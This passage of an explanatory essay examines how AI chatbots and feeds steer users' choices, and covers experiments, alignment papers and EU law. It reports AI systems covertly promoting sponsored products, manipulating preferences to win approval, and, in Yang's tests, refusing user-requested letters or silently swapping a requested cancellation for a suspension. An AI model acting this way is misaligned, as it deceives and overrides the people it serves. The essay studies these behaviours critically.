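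| Comparison | Chose a sponsored book | Share of the persuading chatbot's sponsored picks that it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by chance | 20% | 67% |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 63% |
| Neutral chatbot with the sponsored book first | 26.8% | 56% |

The neutral chatbot is the best comparison for measuring the effect of the instruction to persuade, because the two chatbots had the same interface.

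Pushy selling puts some people off, so the assumption that it drove nobody away may be false. Suppose 5 of the 20 people who would have picked a sponsored book chose something else because they disliked the sales talk. Then only 15 of the 61 buyers would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and the steering caused the other 46 picks, or about three quarters. Two thirds is therefore the minimum share caused by steering, apart from sampling error. The calculation also leaves out anyone the chatbot persuaded to switch from one sponsored book to another.

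None of this shows which buyers were persuaded. Someone who loves family sagas and someone who was talked into buying one may have made the same choice. To tell them apart, researchers would have to watch each buyer choose once with the persuasion and once without it, and the buyer would have to forget the first choice before making the second.

A changed choice also isn't necessarily worse or less her own. A well-read friend who wanted her to enjoy her holiday would probably have changed her choice too. And this test would miss the influence of a chatbot if it left her choice unchanged but gave her a false reason for it.

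### Does the user stand by the choice later?

One could also tell the user how a choice was produced and ask whether she stands by it. In the experiment, most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored. Such approval is weaker evidence that the choice was the user's if the system has also changed the values she used to judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a mathematical form. Engineers usually describe a program's task as collecting as much reward as possible under one fixed rule for scoring its actions, but in this paper the rule can change. θ (theta) stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges the AI, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood, and R_θ(a) is the score she gives action *a* when her mind is in state θ. The AI's action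 can change θ, and therefore how she scores what the AI does.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. Suppose each step is one evening:

| Who is scoring | One evening of conspiracy theories | One evening of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | −100 | 10 |
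| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

No policy is best by the standards of both the earlier and the later Bob. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories three evenings in a row, the earlier Bob scores this policy at −300 and the later Bob scores it at 300. If the AI does nothing for three evenings, the earlier Bob scores that policy at 30 and the later Bob would score it at −300.

An AI that maximises Bob's later approval will convert him even if it has only one evening, because the converted Bob will rate it 100, while an unconverted Bob would have rated it 10. Later approval is therefore not enough to show that the choice was really Bob's, since the system can get that approval by changing him. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, and they think it may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

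Letting Bob score each evening by his preferences at the time only delays the problem. Three evenings of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so converting him gives the higher total from the third evening on. Carroll and colleagues think recommenders trained on long-run engagement come closest to this way of scoring.

Going by his original preferences would protect Bob, but not everyone. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and an AI could encourage him to take it up. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards:

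| Standard | Whose scores count | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each moment's self scores that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The last self scores everything | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The first self scores everything | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
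| Constrained real-time | Each moment's self, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The present self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One self that the designers consider correct | Depends on the self they pick | Depends on the self they pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self must like the policy at least as much as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

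They found that every standard either risks undesirable influence or can be so cautious that the AI often does nothing. Constrained real-time rules out any influence on a person's preferences, which would make it unsuitable for a tutor. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person, present or later, welcomes it. When those versions disagree, the AI may have nothing it can do.

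Some of these verdicts are debatable. Carroll and colleagues count it against a standard if the AI pushes Derek into poetry, but a person can reasonably prefer an unhappy vocation to a contented life without it. The examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows everyone's scores exactly and has the option of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a feed that has to show something.

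Another example shows why a better formula may not help. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the AI to nudge her and leave him alone. No rule based only on the scores can recommend both.

### How did the preference change?

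The difference between Diana and Bob may be how the change came about. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem* and a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her account, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happened, not on whether the new values are good.

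Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley had no interest in jazz until a recommender began showing videos about it. Ammann asks how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

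The clock enthusiast is in much the same position as Finley, since she never set out to learn about clocks. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, and it does seem incomplete, because people often come to love things they never looked for. They also sometimes want a change they can't stop halfway, as when someone hands over her phone for a month because she knows she would ask for it back on the second day.

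Ammann's aim also includes leaving room for people to change. An assistant that suggested hobbies only from this woman's recorded tastes would never have offered her a clock. It would pass most tests for steering, but it could keep her interests the same as they were in January.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such concerns into limits that engineers could measure. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always satisfies it, and they treat influence on preferences as normal. Their proposal has five requirements:

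- A person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict.
- At the end, she should endorse what happened.
- The system should not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape her preferences.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

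One requirement can rule out cases that another would allow. Bob would meet the second, because he ends up endorsing his conversion, but he would presumably fail the fourth. Beth, whose dean had her values replaced overnight, might have no false beliefs, but she would fail the third.

For that third requirement, Kanwal and Tran measure a gap at each time *t*:

gap(t) = distance between average preferences with the system and average preferences under the baseline

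The test caps both the sum of the gaps and the size of any one gap. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss opposing shifts if engineers apply it to a whole population. A feed that pushed half its users to the left and half to the right could show no gap. The cap on single gaps is also described as a limit on speed, but it restricts how far preferences have moved rather than how fast.

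Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the caps for others to choose. They suggest that a human tutor might be the baseline for a tutoring program. The clock enthusiast's hobby might exceed the cap if the baseline were a feed of nothing but recipes, but it probably wouldn't if the baseline were a friend who repairs clocks. They also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for addiction, since the course the person is already on may be the problem.

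### Can the user change direction?

A user who chose freely should be able to choose differently later. Yang tested whether chatbots let people do this. In a scripted ten-round conversation, an executive discussed having removed an employee, then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation. Six models wrote only 197 of the 270 documents requested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4 of its 45, and GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote all 130, so the history seems to have caused the refusals. Newer models may behave differently.

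In 71 of the 197 documents it delivered, the model made changes nobody asked for, mostly by softening the message. In another script, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 did this properly, 36 announced a pause or delay instead, and 45 contained no usable email.

Yang then studied how people respond, using 360 American adults and an assistant whose replies were all written in advance. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and worked with the assistant on a letter praising the start-up. Later in the story, they decided to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling the investment.

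| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without saying so | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| Questioned or resisted the decision openly (three versions) | 46.8% to 59.6% | 46.8% to 59.6% |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 60.7% |

A company that counted only completed tasks would think the substituted letter worked almost as well as the one the user requested. Participants didn't notice much pressure either; those who received the substitute and those who got what they asked for gave the assistant similar ratings for trying to change their minds. Yang proposes judging assistants by "faithful enactment", meaning whether the completed action carries out the user's instruction.

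It is less clear how many people sent a letter they disagreed with. Of the 45 who sent the suspension, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, and the other 34 said they wanted to suspend. But 43% of the people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension, so many participants may never have been firmly set on cancelling. The money was imaginary, and participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves. The lower figures for open resistance are also ambiguous, because some people may have reconsidered after hearing a good argument.

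Being able to reverse a choice also doesn't prove that the choice was the user's own. Bob can ask to stop seeing conspiracy theories at any time, but he won't want to once he believes them.

### Can the user still decide without the system?

As a last check, researchers could withhold an assistant from a random sample of its regular users for two weeks and ask them to choose a novel or settle a quarrel on their own. Their choices should be compared with those of similar people who never relied on the assistant. Almost anyone does worse without a useful tool, so comparing users' unassisted choices with their own assisted ones would make every good assistant look harmful.

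This test would detect dependence. Kanwal and Tran's requirement to keep options open has a related aim, since it draws on a measure of how strongly a person's actions affect what can happen next. But some dependence is harmless, such as a driver's reliance on GPS. People can also decide without the system but still act on preferences they got from it, which may be why switching off X's algorithm didn't noticeably change users' political opinions.

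### Running the tests on real products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* notes that auditing a chatbot is difficult without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Its experiment had a known baseline, but real sponsors may choose to promote products that would have sold well anyway. A company could measure that baseline by giving a random group of customers a chatbot with neutral instructions. If 30% of that group and 45% of the other customers bought a sponsored product, the steering caused at least a third of the sponsored purchases among the other customers, since (45 − 30) / 45 = 1/3.

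| Test | Who could run it on a deployed product | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction | Outsiders with test accounts | The system's output with and without the instruction, given the same history |
| Change the objective | The company, or researchers working with it | The instructions or reward used for each random group, and what each group chose |
| Explain the influence and ask again | The company, or researchers who know how the system works | An accurate account of the influence, and an easy way to reverse the choice |
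| Reverse an earlier direction | Outsiders with test accounts | The conversation history, the new instruction and the action the system took |
| Take the system away | Researchers who recruit users | Choices made during a randomly assigned break, and those of people who never relied on it |

Outside auditors who question a chatbot repeatedly can find a slant in its answers, but not how many people bought something because of it.

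Tests for changed preferences are the hardest to run after the fact, because researchers need to know what people wanted before they used the system and what similar people came to want without it. The clock enthusiast's viewing history doesn't show what she wanted beforehand, since it records only what she did with the clips her feed offered, so someone would have had to ask her in January.

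## Which laws and designs protect real control?

The clock enthusiast can't run most of these tests on her own feed, because the company holds the data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, make these companies explain how their recommenders work and how they have tested them. The Act regulates the design of feeds and settings too.

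### What the Digital Services Act requires

Four of its articles, in the text published by the Council of the EU, bear most directly on users' control:

| Article | What platforms must do | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Avoid interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions | Practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, which the article leaves to those laws |
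| 26 | Mark each advertisement, and name the advertiser and whoever paid | Any advertisement that is properly marked, apart from some forms of targeting |
| 27 | Explain the main ranking criteria and why they matter, and make any choice of ranking easy to reach | Offering only one ranking |
| 38 (very large platforms only) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Keeping the profiled version as the default |

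Article 27 would require the video app to explain in its terms and conditions that watch time counts heavily and why, but not to tell the clock enthusiast why a particular clip appeared between two recipes.

Article 38 lets her opt out of ranking based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. A list of the most popular clips in her country would satisfy the article, even though it would reflect her values no better than her current feed does. A feed built from her written requests might suit her much better, but it could count as profiling. The article protects her from having her tastes predicted, but it does not guarantee her the feed she would choose on reflection.

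### Enforcing the right to choose a feed

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled on this choice in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for Dutch users and to keep it on once they had chosen it, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

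The old setting did change the feed, so it wasn't a placebo, but it failed because the user's decision didn't last. An auditor who checked only whether the option existed, or whether it worked for one session, would have missed the problem.

The campaign group Bits of Freedom also examined Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com in May 2025. The group found possible breaches of Articles 25 and 27, according to EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design* (2025). Its findings are not legal rulings.

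In February 2026, the Commission went beyond individual settings and issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design, including features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, broke the Digital Services Act. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the case falls under the Act's rules on systemic risks, which apply to very large platforms. That approach suits the midnight feed, where the design as a whole keeps the viewer awake even though no single screen deceives her. The findings are not final, and TikTok can respond to them.

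### Would the AI Act ban a chatbot that secretly favours sponsored books?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator notes on its page *Prohibited practices*, but they show how officials are likely to read the law.

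Suppose an online bookshop in Europe uses the chatbot from the book experiment and instructs it to promote sponsored novels without letting customers notice. The first condition is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, which the bookshop does.

Next, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission describes deception as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people in a way that undermines their autonomy. A court could reasonably find that the chatbots in the experiment met this condition. They seldom lied about sponsored books, but they played down the others while appearing to offer disinterested advice. The instruction to conceal the sales effort strengthens the case.

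The definition of manipulation here is broader than Susser and colleagues' because it can cover influence that people notice but can't resist, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses that intent isn't required. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earned good ratings in training. However, it would not normally treat incidental manipulation as purposeful if the provider had taken suitable precautions against significant harm. The midnight feed's designers would therefore have a better defence if they had looked for manipulative patterns.

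The third condition is that the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission thinks an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect one's behaviour. The bookshop's customers lack some of this knowledge. Authorities need not prove that a particular customer would have bought another book, because they can ask whether the technique is likely to impair an average person's decision.

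The experiment supports such a finding, since people chose sponsored books more often with the concealing chatbot than with the neutral one. But a changed choice is only part of the test. The bookshop could argue that its chatbot gave people true reasons to buy a novel and left them free to pick another, as much lawful persuasion does. Hiding the payment weakens this argument, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

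The ban almost certainly doesn't apply, because the harm isn't significant enough to meet the fourth condition. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone. If the chatbot sells a million readers one unwanted novel each at €8, they lose €8 million in total, but each reader loses only €8 and perhaps an afternoon. The Commission treats scale as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant.

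| Condition | The concealing bookshop chatbot |
|---|---|
| Supply or use of an AI system | Met |
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met |
| Material distortion through an impaired decision | Arguable |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Almost certainly not met |

The result would be different if the chatbot used the same tactics to sell fraudulent investments, or to steer doctors towards harmful treatment as in the neurocritical care experiment. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. With penalties this large, it makes sense to reserve the ban for serious harm, but that leaves much covert steering outside it.

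### Whose weaknesses count?

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require that the AI appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission assumes that people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves. One of its examples is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor districts who are in financial trouble.

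The list does not include the clock enthusiast's tiredness at one in the morning. It also does not include loneliness, which the Commission excludes because anyone may experience it. A companion app that exploited a lonely adult's wish for company could still break the first ban if it met all the conditions, for example by fostering an emotional dependence likely to cause serious psychological harm. An app that only kept him using it for another twenty minutes probably would not break that ban.

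### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Ordinary consumer law fits the bookshop better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to change an average consumer's purchase decision, even if it causes no significant harm. It also specifically bans paid editorial content that hides the payment. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cite court rulings that accurate information can mislead if presented in a distorting way, and that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. The bookshop therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that every sentence about the sponsored novel was true.

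The directive is less useful against a feed that keeps someone scrolling at midnight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out that urging people to stay online longer than they intended doesn't directly count as influencing a purchase, so addictive design breaks the directive only in some cases.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to close such gaps. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents member states' governments, had taken a position on it when it was published. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports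 that the proposals would ban "dark patterns", design tricks such as false claims that a product is almost sold out. Fines for cross-border abuses could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would also add an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. The switch would help a viewer who wants to stop autoplay from keeping her awake, but it would do little for someone who never opens the settings. The British default trials suggest that many people keep whatever a company has preselected. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues on behalf of the campaign network European Digital Rights that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

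In a position paper on dark patterns, the German digital industry association BVDW (2025) asks lawmakers to separate unfair manipulation from permissible design and notes that "dark pattern" has no uniform definition. The request is fair because a prominent button can trick users or help them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but think its text needs clarification. They leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people when AI agents act on their behalf.

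Britain also relies partly on settings. Its Online Safety Act 2023 will require the largest platforms to offer adults tools to filter some kinds of content. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission uses its general power against unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. New York and California passed laws in 2024 restricting personalised feeds for children. These rules offer little to the clock enthusiast, because she is an adult, has bought nothing and can close the app whenever she likes.

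### Does it help to disclose a nudge?

Many of these laws rely on disclosure, on the assumption that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this assumption in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015) by asking people to complete a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide. Some forms had preselected options that favoured prolonging life, and others had preselected options that favoured comfort. The defaults still influenced people's choices when they were told about the preselection, whether they were told before filling in the form or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers.

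This result suggests that designers of helpful defaults don't need to hide them. The app that switches off autoplay at eleven could tell people it does this and still help them sleep. But the result also makes disclosure a weak defence against defaults that serve the company. The warnings in the biased writing tools and the labels on sponsored books also had little or no detectable effect. People should still receive such information, since they may want to complain or leave, but regulators shouldn't assume that it removes the influence.

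### How accurate are platforms' explanations?

Some platforms go further than Article 27 requires by explaining individual recommendations. In a 2024 study, Sepehr Mousavi, Krishna Gummadi and Savvas Zannettou compared the explanations from TikTok's "why this video" feature with the behaviour of automated accounts. The explanations were largely generic, and some didn't match what the accounts had done.

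Advertising explanations have had similar faults. In 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they knew which targeting criteria they had chosen. Facebook's explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They tended to give only one of the chosen criteria, apparently the most common. If a clockmaker targeted adults who used a smartphone and collected antique clocks, an explanation that mentioned only smartphones would be true but nearly useless.

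Both studies are several years old, and these systems change quickly. But their method is still useful because researchers can check an explanation only if they know the true cause or control the account's history.

Even an accurate explanation may not improve decisions. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) reviews experiments on popular techniques for explaining AI outputs. The explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong answers, accepting right ones, or predicting what the system would do next. The paper concludes that it is more important for users to know when a system is likely to fail than to have a general account of how it works.

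### Designing for competence and authenticity

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI can weaken two parts of autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine. A doctor loses competence if she can no longer tell good advice from bad, and authenticity if her values shift in ways she can't notice and assess. They propose different remedies for each loss.

A warning that gives a specific reason for doubt is more useful than a standing notice that AI makes mistakes. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction, searches people's medication purchases, which can include painkillers for their pets. If it noted that a vet had prescribed the drug, the doctor would know why the score might be wrong. A book chatbot could similarly show a note that it has found no independent reviews of a novel.

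Another remedy is to give people and AI separate tasks. In one study that Buijsman and colleagues cite, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of a report than when they wrote it themselves. In a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and women were referred if either found signs of cancer. This detected cancer more effectively than the usual two radiologists and saved work. The radiologist also kept practising her whole skill instead of mainly looking for the software's mistakes. However, the study did not test whether radiologists kept their skills or felt more in control over the years.

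The woman writing to her council could use an assistant in a similar way. If it gave no input until she had written her own case, and then listed objections, she would decide what mattered to her first and still learn about the local shops.

To protect authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", deliberate pauses or prompts that encourage people to reflect on their values, though they admit that more evidence is needed. The clock enthusiast would need such a prompt well before December.

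### Thinking before accepting advice

There is better evidence that friction can improve particular decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients. An AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

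People followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think than when it only explained the advice, but they still sometimes followed it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking.

A company that chose designs by satisfaction scores would probably drop these prompts, and sometimes it would be right to. Few readers want to write down their own list of holiday novels before a chatbot will suggest one, and someone who uses an assistant because writing is difficult for her may lose more from a delay than she gains. Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing some skill is harmless if a tool helps a person reach her larger goals. The case for the prompts is stronger for medical or financial advice, where a wrong answer does more harm than a half-minute wait.

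Ranking posts by what users say they want would demand less daily effort from them, although in Milli and colleagues' simulation it also removed posts from political opponents. A reasonable version would let people choose this ranking and change it easily, and would occasionally prompt them to confirm or update their preferences.

### Keeping payment out of the advice

For sponsored recommendations, the simplest protection is to stop payment from influencing the advice. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) uses independent advice as a benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform away from it, including sponsorship, promoting its own products and keeping people engaged. Users often can't tell which of these objectives put an item at the top. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful platforms, stops them from favouring their own products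 in rankings, but Franck and Peitz conclude that it doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such.

A chatbot could choose and describe five novels without any information about who had paid for promotion, while a separate program placed a labeled advertisement beside the answer. The book experiment didn't test this exact design, but the instruction to persuade had a much larger effect there than labels and a warning. Changing the instruction therefore seems more promising than disclosing it to customers.

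The company would lose income from persuasive sales talk and might charge users instead. Some people would reasonably choose a free assistant that discloses its sponsors. Separation also wouldn't remove any bias towards famous publishers that the model had learned from its training data, so auditors would still need to compare its answers.

### When protection overrides the user

Rules that protect vulnerable people can treat them as less able to choose than they are. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If rules for older, ill and isolated people all apply, a chatbot may follow the strictest one and deny this person company that would help. Someone outside the protected groups, such as a forty-year-old going through a divorce, may get no protection.

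Xu and colleagues propose that chatbots respond to what happens in a conversation, such as growing dependence or a request to confirm a delusion. Users in certain groups would still get more protection. This matters most for children, because harm to their expectations of relationships may never show in what they type. This approach seems fairer than relying on a fixed list of groups. But a system has to watch for signs of dependence in order to respond to it, and a company could use the same signs to keep the user talking. The company would need strict limits on how else it used them.

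### Does the law look for agency in the wrong place?

In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) questions a more basic assumption of European and British laws, that agency is something a person possesses and a platform either respects or damages. Because of this assumption, the laws give people tools to exercise their agency, such as consent forms, filters and the option of a feed without profiling. Mbioh argues that a person's choices on TikTok or YouTube arise from interacting with the system, so there may be no separate, already formed intention for these tools to protect.

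The objection fits the clock enthusiast quite well. In January she didn't want to see clocks or avoid them, so a filter would have been useless to her. Mbioh worries more about people in a crisis. Someone whose marriage is ending may search for guidance without knowing what kind he wants, and the feed may lead him to a licensed therapist or to a self-proclaimed expert who blames everything on his wife. The feed could shape what he decides to do about his marriage as well as how he spends the evening.

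However, part of Mbioh's argument depends on the claim that these systems may predict what keeps people engaged with over 90% accuracy, leaving a negligible gap between prediction and behaviour. That figure isn't a measurement of how well they predict people's decisions, and accurate prediction wouldn't prove control anyway. A waiter who knows that a regular customer will order the soup hasn't made her want it. The experiments on political feeds also found mostly small effects on people's views, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems largely form people's intentions.

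The laws also address more than individual choices. The AI Act can apply to manipulation that nobody intended, and the Commission's case against TikTok concerns the design of the whole service. Mbioh calls for "relational governance" but gives regulators little guidance on what to require instead of filters and consent. Regulators could require companies to test how their feeds change people's interests over time and to let outside researchers check the results. Users would still need the off switch, because they should be able to stop a feed without waiting for those results.
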